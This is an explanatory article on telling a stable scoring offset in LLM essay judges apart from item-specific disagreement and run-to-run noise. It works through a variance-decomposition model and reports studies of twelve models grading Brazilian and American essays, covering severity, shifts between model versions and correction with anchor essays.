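# Stable but shifted, or unstable? Telling a moved scoring threshold from run-to-run variation in language model outputs

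## Stable offset, item-specific disagreement and run-to-run noise

A large language model produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates according to their probabilities. People use these models to judge things as well as write, such as to grade student essays, pick the better of two answers, or sort documents into relevant and irrelevant. A model used this way is called an "LLM judge". Tiwari (2026) notes in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* that LLM judges are appealing because they are faster and cheaper than human evaluators.

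Suppose that teachers have graded a hundred essays and a model gives the same essays different marks. The model may have a stricter or more lenient threshold, meaning that it requires more or less evidence than the teachers do before it gives a higher mark. It would then give the same shifted marks if the essays were submitted again, and a fixed correction would repair them. Or the model's output may be unstable, in which case a second submission would produce different marks, and the remedy is to average over repeated runs. The model may also disagree with the teachers about particular essays in the same way every time, marking some too high and others too low, which neither remedy would fix. Factual questions raise the same problem, because a false answer can vary from run to run or repeat, and researchers disagree about which of these to call hallucination.

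Some of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. *Judge AI* (2026), a study that cast OpenAI's GPT as an appeals judge at a war-crimes tribunal, gives the model's temperature range as 0 to 2, with higher values making the output more random. At zero, the model picks the most probable word at every step.

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Confidence calibration concerns whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence and is right about nine times in ten. Scale calibration concerns whether a 6 from the model means the same as a 6 from the human graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses the word in this sense when it advises schools to calibrate an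 essay grader against a sample that people have scored. A judge can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. For example, a judge that marks every essay one point low and reports a zero chance of matching the human mark has perfect confidence calibration but a badly calibrated scale.

### A score in four parts

Call the trusted score for an item its reference value. This may be a human mark, a computed answer or a known fact. Any score that a model returns then splits into four parts:

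score = reference value + severity + item-specific disagreement + run noise

or, for item i on run r,

Xᵢᵣ = Tᵢ + s + dᵢ + eᵢᵣ

Severity, s, is the model's average displacement from the reference over all items and runs, so a severe judge has a negative s and a lenient one a positive s. Item-specific disagreement, dᵢ, is the further displacement that recurs on every run of item i. It averages to zero over the items because s already includes the average. Run noise, eᵢᵣ, is the remainder, which changes from run to run and averages to zero over many runs of the same item.

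*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial built on simulated ratings, divides scores more finely, with separate terms for the prompt wording, the model and each of their combinations with the item. With one model and one wording, these terms stay the same on every run, so they become part of s and dᵢ. Kishore's equation also has no reference value. It measures how far scores carry over from one acceptable set-up to another, and the comparison with human raters is a separate step.

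The four-part model shows what averaging can achieve. Average k runs of item i and subtract the reference value. What remains is s + dᵢ + ēᵢ, where ēᵢ is the average noise over the k runs. Squaring gives

s² + dᵢ² + ēᵢ² + 2sdᵢ + 2sēᵢ + 2dᵢēᵢ

Now average over the items and take the expected value over runs. The term 2sdᵢ vanishes because the dᵢ average to zero, and the last two terms vanish because the noise does. Write D for the variance of dᵢ across items and N for the variance of the noise in a single run. The average of k independent runs has noise variance N/k, so

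expected squared error = s² + D + N/k

Only the last term contains k. More runs shrink the noise and leave severity and item-specific disagreement exactly as they were.

This result assumes that the model version, prompt and settings stay the same, so that s and dᵢ are constants. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses the same step in a related derivation, where a judge's bias is constant once the experimenter has fixed the choice of judge, while the independent noise terms average out. The runs must also be independent. If the noise in each pair of runs has a positive correlation ρ, the last term becomes N(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, which never falls below ρN however many runs there are. The formula also treats the reference as exact, so any errors by the human graders are included in s and dᵢ and look like the model's.

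The formula also treats scores as numbers with equal steps between them, which yes-or-no verdicts are not. The natural equivalent of averaging for verdicts is a majority vote. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the accuracy of a vote depends on whether the calls tend to be correct as well as how much they vary. If a model gives the right verdict on 40% of calls, a single call is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three calls is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 75% of the time.

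### Three models, three items

In a hypothetical example, three items have reference scores of 4, 6 and 8. Model A returns 3, 5 and 7 on every run. Model B returns 2, 4 and 6 for the first item over three runs, 4, 6 and 8 for the second, and 6, 8 and 10 for the third. Model C returns 5, 5 and 8 on every run.

| | Severity s | Item-specific variance D | Run variance N | Expected squared error, 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
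|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If Model B's three scores for each item are equally likely, its run variance is 8/3, the mean of the squared differences from the reference (−2, 0 and +2). In this example, the differences happen to cancel, so the item averages match the reference scores of 4, 6 and 8 exactly. Three new draws per item would seldom cancel exactly, so averaging three runs still leaves a variance of 8/3 ÷ 3, or about 0.89.

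On a single run, Model B is the least accurate of the three. When its scores are averaged over four runs, its expected error equals Model C's, and with five or more runs it is the most accurate. Averaging does not improve Model A, but adding one point to every score removes all its error. Neither correction helps Model C, because its average offset is already zero and it makes the same errors on the first two items in every run.

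Model A's scores have a correlation of 1.0 with the reference because correlation ignores a constant shift, so a study that reported only correlations would miss the shift. Model C's correlation is 0.87. Pass-or-fail labels hide the difference between the two models. With a pass mark of 6, the reference passes the second and third items, while Models A and C both pass only the third, on every run. Distinguishing Model A's shifted scale from Model C's item-specific disagreement using pass-or-fail labels takes more items and separate measures of how well a model discriminates and how readily it gives a pass, which psychologists write as d′ and c.

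### Why both a reference and a second run

Suppose that nobody has scored the items, and that all one has is the model's output on repeated runs. Subtracting one run from another gives

Xᵢ₁ − Xᵢ₂ = eᵢ₁ − eᵢ₂

Half the average squared difference estimates N. The reference value, the severity and the item-specific disagreement all cancel in the subtraction, so more runs cannot recover them. An accurate judge would also return Model A's scores of 3, 5 and 7 if the items were worth 3, 5 and 7. Adding another model helps a little. If two models differ by a steady two points, at least one of them is off the reference scale, but the comparison does not show which one. Agreement would not show that both are accurate either, since, as Kishore warns, models whose training data overlap may share the same flaws.

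Now suppose instead that we have a full set of reference scores but only one run. The errors are Xᵢ₁ − Tᵢ = s + dᵢ + eᵢ₁. With enough items, their average is a good estimate of severity. With Model B's noise and a hundred items, the standard error of that average is about 0.16 points if the noise is independent across items. However, the spread of the errors around their average estimates D + N, and the data can't separate the two. Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how finely benchmarks with LLM judges can resolve differences between systems, concludes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Anand therefore ran every judgment three times. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has one observation for each combination of conditions, and acknowledges that its highest-order interaction is therefore mixed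 with residual error.

Model B shows how misleading one run over a few items can be. Its first run gives scores of 2, 4 and 6, which looks like Model A with twice the severity. Its second run looks flawless, and its third looks lenient by two points. If each item's scores had come in a different order across the runs, one run could have given 6, 4 and 8. The errors would then be +2, −2 and 0, which is Model C's pattern with errors twice as large.

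A second run on the same items, compared with the same reference, separates item-specific disagreement from run-to-run noise. The calculation subtracts the average error from each item's error on both runs, then multiplies the two results. The average of these products estimates D, because persistent disagreement contributes to it and independent noise tends to average out. For Model C, the products are 1, 1 and 0, which average to the 0.67 in the table.

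### Four kinds of repetition

"We repeated the test" can describe four different experiments: running the same prompt again, running it at temperature zero, rewording the prompt, or using a new dataset.

Submitting the same prompt again under the same settings measures only run noise. Kishore simulated three models rating 120 written requests by learners of English, under four wordings of one rubric and with five runs each. Agreement across the five runs of any one model and wording, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between .91 and .94, where 1 is perfect. Yet the generalizability coefficient, which estimates how dependably a single score would rank the requests if other acceptable models and wordings were used, was only .74. Most of the gap comes from models and wordings disagreeing about particular requests in the same way on every run. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the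 figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any real model.

Even this simplest repeat can fail without warning. Anand's calls passed through a gateway that stored responses and sent back the stored copy. In 99.8% of the repeated cells, the "new" answer was byte-for-byte identical to the old one, so run noise appeared to be zero. Identifiers attached to each response revealed the problem. Without them, any noise in the first draw would have stayed in the scores and been mistaken for stable disagreement.

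Repeating the prompt at temperature zero removes the deliberate randomness, and comparing the results with those from the ordinary setting shows how much of the run noise it caused. Some noise usually remains on hosted models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces it mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, and so on other customers' traffic. A tiny difference can then decide which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses. The remaining noise varies greatly between judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

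A model's scores can stop varying between runs and still be wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty asked three small open models to choose the best of five answers, a hundred times per question. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, their reliability coefficient, McDonald's omega, lay between 0.42 and 0.80. At zero it was exactly 1 for every model on every benchmark. They call this "fixed randomness", since a hundred copies of one output must agree whatever its quality. Suppose an essay is worth 6, and a model scores it 5 on half its runs and 7 on the other half. At temperature zero, the same model might return 7 every time, which would replace the noise with a fixed error of one point.

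Some newer models do not permit the test. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, silently ignores the setting. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes an Anthropic notice that any non-default value returns an error. Returning an error is safer, because a researcher using OpenRouter could set the temperature to zero, receive ordinary sampled output and report it as a temperature-zero result.

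Rewording the prompt tests whether severity and item-specific disagreement are general to the model or specific to one set of instructions. To measure the effect of phrasing, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) sets out a design in which the items must stay fixed while the scoring instruction changes. Kishore adds that the wordings may differ in the order of the descriptors, the role that the prompt assigns to the model or the output format, but must keep the same rubric. A prompt with an extra criterion is a different instrument, so a change in scores under it is little evidence of sensitivity to wording.

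Testing a reworded prompt requires a new run, so some answers would have changed even with the original wording. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, subtracts this run-to-run variation. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, first under a benchmark's standard instructions and then under instructions that put accuracy first. The outcome (a win for either side, or a tie) differed on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the comparisons without changing the instructions altered 21.2% of outcomes under the standard instructions and 19.3% under the new ones. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves 6.7 percentage points for the change of instructions. By Kishore's rule, even this remainder is not a pure wording effect, because Yorke changed the criteria themselves. Yorke describes the comparisons as contrasts between whole packages of instructions.

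An offset measured on one dataset may not carry over to another, because severity is an average over a particular collection of items. Whether it does can be tested on a new dataset with its own reference scores. Model C scores its first item one point too high, so it would be a lenient judge on a dataset of similar items. On a dataset of items like its second, it would be a severe one. The model is the same in both cases, but disagreement that was item-specific in a mixed dataset becomes severity when all the items are alike.

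New datasets usually differ in many ways at once. Sunkavalli's two collections of essays, one Brazilian and one American, differ in language, rubric, scale, student population, genre and kind of human scorer. A change in severity between them would show that a correction from one does not suit the other, but not why. Sunkavalli could isolate one of these factors, the rubric's structure, by having the models score some of the Brazilian essays again with a single overall mark instead of five separate ones.

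### Reliability and validity

Specialists in educational and psychological measurement have long distinguished reliability, the consistency of a score when the measurement is repeated, from validity, which is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Repeated runs give evidence about reliability, but validity needs evidence from outside the model. A model can do very well on one and badly on the other. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty give the example of a weather forecaster that makes the same prediction for the same day every time and is therefore reliable, even if the prediction is wrong.

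In Tiwari's experiment, two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the identical score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Compared with the average of nine human annotators, LLaMA's scores were 23.0 points too high and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high. The annotators agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so unreliable human scores are an unlikely explanation. A constant offset doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because the models' correlations with the human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340, and subtracting a constant would not change them. Both models would still have passed a check of repeatability alone. They are weak judges by current standards, and the answers came from GPT-2, an even older and weaker model, so a stronger judge should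 not be expected to produce the same numbers.

Kishore's simulation contains a case that is harder to detect, because the model judges also pass the comparison with people. Kishore gave the models' scores a bonus for longer responses that the human ratings lacked, and set the models' average score to match the human average. The combined score from three models and four wordings correlated at .88 with the human mean, and the two averages differed by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Only a regression of the model–human difference on response length revealed the bias. On a scale of 0 to 5, the difference rose by 0.23 points for each additional standard deviation of length, about nine and a half words. In the four-part model, this is item-specific disagreement that consistently favours longer responses from run to run, with severity close to zero.

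## Twelve language models grading the same essays

Kishore's figures came from a simulation. In August 2026, Sunkavalli measured the same kinds of error in real grading by having twelve language models each mark the same 977 Brazilian essays three times. The models differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and removing most of the randomness hardly changed their average marks.

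The essays are practice answers for the ENEM, the national exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. An ENEM essay gets five marks, for written Portuguese, treatment of the topic, argument, cohesion and a proposed solution to the problem in the question. Each mark runs from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. Sunkavalli took up to 125 essays on each of eight topics, sampling across the range of human scores. A second collection contains 1,400 American school essays from a 2012 competition called ASAP, each scored by two trained raters.

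The panel consisted of six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model. All twelve ran on Amazon Bedrock at a temperature of 0.7 and gave their marks without writing out any reasoning first. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven models graded the American essays.

The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Sunkavalli controlled the record of this, so outsiders cannot confirm its date. The model responses and analysis code are available, so others can recheck the results.

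### Why every judge marked every essay

Human graders usually mark different batches of essays, so a low average could mean a severe grader or a weak batch. Because Sunkavalli's judges all marked the same essays, a difference between two judges' averages reflects the judges. Each average covers 2,931 totals, so run-to-run variation adds almost nothing to that difference.

The repeated runs then separate steady disagreement from noise. Write the total that judge j gives essay i on run r as

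Xᵢⱼᵣ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

Here m is the overall average, aᵢ is how far the panel marks essay i above or below that average, and bⱼ is judge j's severity relative to the panel. The term cᵢⱼ is judge j's disagreement with the panel about essay i in particular, which recurs on every run, and eᵢⱼᵣ is random variation between runs.

The variance of a judge's three totals for one essay estimates the noise variance. Averaging the three totals, then removing the essay's average and the judge's average, leaves a residual. The variance of these residuals estimates the variance of cᵢⱼ plus a third of the noise variance, so subtracting that third gives the variance of cᵢⱼ alone. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used a similar decomposition on 120 essays by learners of Chinese, with two human and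 seven AI raters. Each rater scored an essay only once on each scale, so run noise could not be separated from the raters' steady disagreements.

### A spread of 219 points

The figures below compare each judge's average score with the human scores. A negative number means the judge was more severe than the humans. The American essays come in four sets with different scales, so their figure is a percentage of the score range, averaged over the sets.

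| Judge | Brazilian essays: severity (points of 1,000) | Brazilian essays: correlation with human total | American essays: severity (% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | not run |
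| Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human totals and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. This gap of 219 points depends little on which essays were sampled. When Sunkavalli resampled the essays a thousand times, 95% of the gaps fell between 212 and 226. Yet the models' correlations with the human totals all lie between .47 and .56. Llama 4 and Sonnet 4.6 both correlate at .53, so a school choosing between them by correlation would see no difference, even though their average totals for the same essays are 149 points apart.

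Quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that penalises large gaps more heavily than small ones, ranged from .18 to .38. A constant shift in scores can lower kappa, but readers cannot tell from a low value whether a judge is too strict, too lenient or just inaccurate.

Trained human raters differ far less in severity than the model judges do. On each American set, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges tend to span a wider range than two raters would, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for the difference in number. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

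Severity matters most where a score has an absolute meaning, such as a pass mark. Sunkavalli also expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores, but found no reliable sign that it did. The largest reversal between two judges was .029 in kappa, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to .107. The test could have missed smaller effects.

### Where the variance comes from

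Sunkavalli's analysis divides the variance of the Brazilian totals into six parts. The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 836 | 29 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 117 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 64 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 16 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 59 | 14.3% |
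| Replication | 1,877 | 43 | 7.8% |

The topic component reflects the panel giving higher marks to essays on some topics than on others. The essay component, by far the largest, is the variation the judges agree on among essays on the same topic. A grading system should measure this variation, provided that the judges agree for the right reasons.

The judge component, which is severity, has a standard deviation of 64 points and is the largest source of disagreement among the judges. The judge-by-topic component, which is the extra strictness or leniency a judge shows on particular topics, is very small at 1.0%. A judge that was severe on one of the eight topics was about as severe on the others, which favours the idea of a fixed threshold, at least within one exam.

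Judge-by-essay variance comes from each judge's consistent disagreement with the rest of the panel about particular essays. Even if two judges had the same severity and no run noise, their totals for an essay would typically differ by about 83 points, the square root of twice 3,471. Replication is run noise, and averaging three runs reduces its standard deviation from 43 points to 25. The three components that involve the judge and recur on every run together have about four times the variance of the noise.

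These shares depend on the study's design. Sampling essays across the whole range of scores affects the essay component, and a panel of more similar models would have a smaller judge component.

This calculation does not use the human scores, so it counts a mistake that all twelve judges make about an essay as part of the essay component. The published errors allow a rough estimate of how much error the judges share. After each judge's average offset is subtracted, its three-run totals still differ from the human totals by 153 to 180 points (root-mean-square error). The squared error averages about 25,600 across the twelve judges. The judges' individual disagreements and the remaining noise have a combined variance of about 4,300 (3,471 + 245 + a third of 1,877), or one sixth of the squared error. The other five sixths are disagreement between the panel as a whole and the human scores. By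 this estimate, most of the error that remains after calibration is common to all twelve judges, although Sunkavalli describes it as judge-specific.

### How good are the human scores?

Errors shared by the whole panel could come from the models or from the human graders. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) favour the first explanation. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models missed the human mark in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, 3.4 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. But a mistake by the human marker would also put all three models on the same side of the mark. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the result fits either explanation.

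There are good reasons to doubt the human scores for the Brazilian essays. Rossman, Silveira and Mauá (2026) explain in *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays* that at least two certified raters independently mark each essay in the official exam, and a third can review it if they differ too much. Sunkavalli's essays, however, come from an extended version of *Essay-BR*, a collection that Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) built from two websites where students submit practice essays. Marinho and colleagues converted the sites' marks to the exam's scale. The sites do not disclose how they collect and grade the essays, and the collection does not identify the graders.

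Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024), in *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, had two experienced graders re-mark 386 essays from one of these sites. The graders' totals differed from each other by 128 points (root-mean-square), but from the site's by 264 and 238. Before any correction, the totals from Sunkavalli's judges differed from the human totals for their essays by 165 to 243 points. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that experienced graders would match these scores no better than the models did.

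The other site supplied 3,772 of the original 4,570 essays, and its marks are skewed towards the top of the scale. Silveira and colleagues speculate that weak essays go unsubmitted or ungraded, or that the site inflates its marks. If it does inflate them, part of the judges' apparent severity comes from comparing their scores with inflated marks.

A better human reference could therefore move all twelve severities up or down together. It would not change the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe judges, because the human score cancels when one judge's average is subtracted from another's. On the American essays, all eleven judges were more severe than the two trained raters on all four sets, so the judges' severity relative to people is not limited to the Brazilian websites.

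### Repeatable marks

To measure how reproducible each judge's scores are, Sunkavalli used a dependability coefficient,

φ(k) = E / (E + Rⱼ/k)

where E is the variance between essays, Rⱼ is judge j's own run variance and k is the number of runs in the average. A value of 1 means that a judge would reproduce its scores exactly. Putting in the variances from the table, 13,716 and 1,877, gives .88 for one run and .96 for three. The judges' run variances differ by a factor of about six, but nine of them reach .80, a common standard, with a single run. The three Nova models need two.

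The coefficient comes from generalizability theory, where dependability usually has a broader meaning. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, explain that it describes reliability for absolute decisions such as pass or fail. A judge's severity is a source of error in such decisions, but Sunkavalli's formula leaves it out, along with the judge's disagreements about particular essays. If a school picked one of the twelve judges at random, the three judge components would belong in the denominator. Adding them reduces the coefficient from .88 to .59, and no number of runs would raise it above .64. A φ of .88 therefore does not guarantee that students would get the same pass or fail result from a different judge.

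Sunkavalli next had eleven judges mark 125 of the essays at temperature zero, three times each. Each judge's run variance fell by between 38% and 100%, and one judge gave identical marks every time. No judge's severity moved by more than 9 points. This is the study's strongest evidence that the shift is stable. If random sampling had caused the judges' low marks, removing much or all of it should have moved their averages by more than a few points.

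Corsi and colleagues found the same combination in the British assignments. They had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times at temperature zero. Each model's repeated marks were nearly identical, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when the marks are the same) between .968 and .999. The models' marks still averaged 0.8 to 4.2 points below the human marks on a scale of 100, depending on the model and the university.

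The judges were consistent but not as accurate as a person. On the American essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's error with the difference between the two human raters. The best judge's error was smaller than that difference on only one of the four sets.

### Severity as a threshold

An average offset in points treats a step from 40 to 80 as equal to a step from 160 to 200. Many-facet Rasch measurement avoids this by modelling the probability of each mark. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the original model in 1960 for test questions, with one number for a person's ability and one for a question's difficulty. The version with raters dates from 1989. Sunkavalli's form of it is

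log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − αⱼ − δₘ − ρᵣ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an essay gets mark k instead of the mark just below it, such as 160 instead of 120. On the right, θᵢ is the quality of essay i, αⱼ is the severity of judge j, δₘ is the difficulty of earning marks on skill m (cohesion, for instance), ρᵣ is the effect of the run and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up to mark k from the one below. Sunkavalli set the human reference's severity to zero. A severe judge has a positive α here but a negative value in the table of judges.

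Human graders may be equally likely to give an essay 120 or 160 for cohesion. For such an essay, Llama 3.3 has an α of −0.38, so its odds of giving 160 rather than 120 are e^0.38, or about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 59%. For Sonnet 4.6, with an α of 2.34, the probability is 9%.

The model assumes a constant threshold, because α is the same for every essay, skill and step on the scale. Fitting the model always produces a value of α, even when a single number describes the judge poorly. Any departures from a constant threshold go into the residuals, the differences between the actual marks and those the model predicts.

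Sunkavalli's residuals show that a judge's five marks for an essay were more alike than the Rasch model allows, apparently because one overall impression influenced all five. This halo effect roughly halved when six of the judges gave each mark in a separate call. Human graders show it too, and a comparison on the same essays gave no credible evidence that the language models were worse. Because of this misfit, Sunkavalli treats the Rasch estimates as a description and checks them against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order. The Rasch model adds little when no scores are missing. It helps more when most raters have seen only some of the essays, since, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* points out, it needs no guesses for the missing scores.

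Language models and people often give unexpected ratings to different items, even after severity is accounted for. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models separately to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 news summaries. For each summary and each aspect rated, they measured the residual, which is the gap between the ratings and the Rasch model's predictions. When they compared three human experts with the seven larger LLM judges, the two groups' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of .69, but the sizes of their residuals had a correlation of only .09. The LLM judges had particular trouble with factual consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source.

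### Is the threshold constant?

A constant threshold should produce about the same offset for weak and strong essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human totals for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. They seem to have compressed the scale, so adding the same number of points to every score would not correct it.

Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect judges. Suppose an essay deserves 800 but a generous grader gives it 960. The error helps put the essay in the top fifth, and a judge that correctly gives it 800 then looks 160 points too severe. The opposite happens at the bottom. This is regression to the mean, and unreliable human scores make it stronger.

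Sunkavalli tested whether rater error caused the compression on the American essays by sorting them by the first rater's score and measuring the judges against the second rater's. The second rater's errors are independent of the sorting, so they cannot create the pattern. All eleven judges still showed compression on two of the four essay sets. It was absent on a third. On the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge showed the reverse and was relatively harder on the weaker essays. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Brazilian figures exaggerate it by an unknown amount.

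Corsi and colleagues report compression at all three British universities. A ten-point difference between two human marks corresponded to a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points between the models' marks. They sorted the assignments by a single human mark, so the same caution applies. The standard deviation of the models' marks was also only 46% to 83% of that of the human marks. This comparison doesn't depend on sorting, but errors by the human markers would widen the human spread too. Explicit instructions to counter the compression didn't improve any model's accuracy, and they lowered the marks of two models that already marked too low on average.

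When the instructions were reworded, the judges still differed widely in severity, but which of two judges was stricter sometimes changed. With an independently written version of the Portuguese rubric, 3 of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven judges changed order (Kendall's τ = .89). In English, about 12 pairs did (τ = .56). Near-ties may explain some of this reordering. On the first American set, nine of the eleven judges were within 7% of the score range of one another, so small changes could reorder them. The overall spread in severity on that set was 33% of the range under the old wording and 26% under the new.

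Changing the essays has a larger effect. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but on the American ones it was more severe than six of the other ten. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe judge in Portuguese and the sixth most severe in English. Even within the American collection, Qwen3's scores were below the human raters' by 1% of the range on the fourth set and by 32% on the third. After adjusting for differences between the human scores in the two collections, Sunkavalli still found that judges' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of those scores.

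The rubric alone can have nearly as large an effect. On the same Brazilian essays, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. A change of −0.79 is roughly 140 points. So a severity of −189 describes Sonnet 4.6 with one rubric on one collection of essays, and it can be wrong for the next exam even though it is stable when the same test is run again.

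### New versions of the same model

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and severity changed in every pair. The American figures are differences between the averages in the table of judges. Positive numbers mean the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Brazilian essays (points of 1,000) | American essays (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | not run |
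| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −2.0 |

Sunkavalli swapped the "old" and "new" labels at random to find out how large a shift chance could produce. All five Brazilian shifts exceeded the 99% limit from these random swaps, but the two Sonnet updates moved marks in opposite directions. The shift from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 also changed direction between the Brazilian and American essays. Adding 133 points to Sonnet 4.6's marks would bring them into line with Sonnet 4.5's on the Brazilian essays, but a comparable increase would widen the gap on the American ones.

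Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but leave agreement with the human scores about the same, so a school watching only agreement would miss the change. The prediction was wrong, as agreement changed measurably in four of the five pairs. The comparisons cannot show whether the models themselves caused the shifts, because all the calls went through Bedrock, which may have changed its own software or settings between versions. A model's name on such a platform also does not always refer to a fixed set of files.

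If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, with no change in the students' writing. The school can measure this shift by keeping a fixed set of anchor essays and having both versions mark them. Subtracting one version's mark from the other's for each essay removes the effect of essay quality, so a small set is enough to detect a large shift. For the five pairs, these differences had standard deviations between 47 and 104 points, so with twenty essays the standard error of the average difference is between about 11 and 23 points.

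In simulations from the study's data, twenty anchors were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point Opus shift, took about a hundred. Monitoring agreement could also reveal the largest Sonnet shift, but less reliably, and a change in agreement does not show which way the marks moved.

### Correcting marks with anchor essays

Anchors with human scores can also help correct a judge's severity. The simplest method averages the difference between the judge's marks and the human scores on the anchors, then subtracts that average from every later mark. Sunkavalli tested this on Brazilian essays that had not served as anchors. Without correction, the judges' root-mean-square error averaged 191 points across the panel. Ten anchors reduced it to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160. Thirty anchors gave nearly all the benefit because an average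 offset can be estimated from a few essays, and the remaining errors vary from essay to essay.

More elaborate corrections did little better. Adjusting the spread of the marks as well as their average brought the error to 154 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Matching the whole distribution of human scores gave an error of 178 points, because a hundred essays are too few to estimate its shape. Corsi and colleagues found much the same with the British assignments. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised the error to 7.6, slightly worse than no correction, because it magnified Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments.

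Sunkavalli also tested a pass mark of 600 using Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges. Before correction, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's, and 1% did the opposite. Correction with a hundred anchors reduced the wrongful fails to 10% but increased the wrongful passes to 16%, because it raised every mark by the same amount and so lifted some weak essays above the pass mark. In total, 26% of the essays still had the wrong result, down from 57%.

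Some of that 26% may be due to the websites' scores, but how much is unknown because these essays have no second set of human marks. The first American set has one. With the second rater's score as the standard and a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays in that set, with a median of 66%, while the first rater wrongly failed 4%.

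## Judges whose verdicts change when the question is repeated

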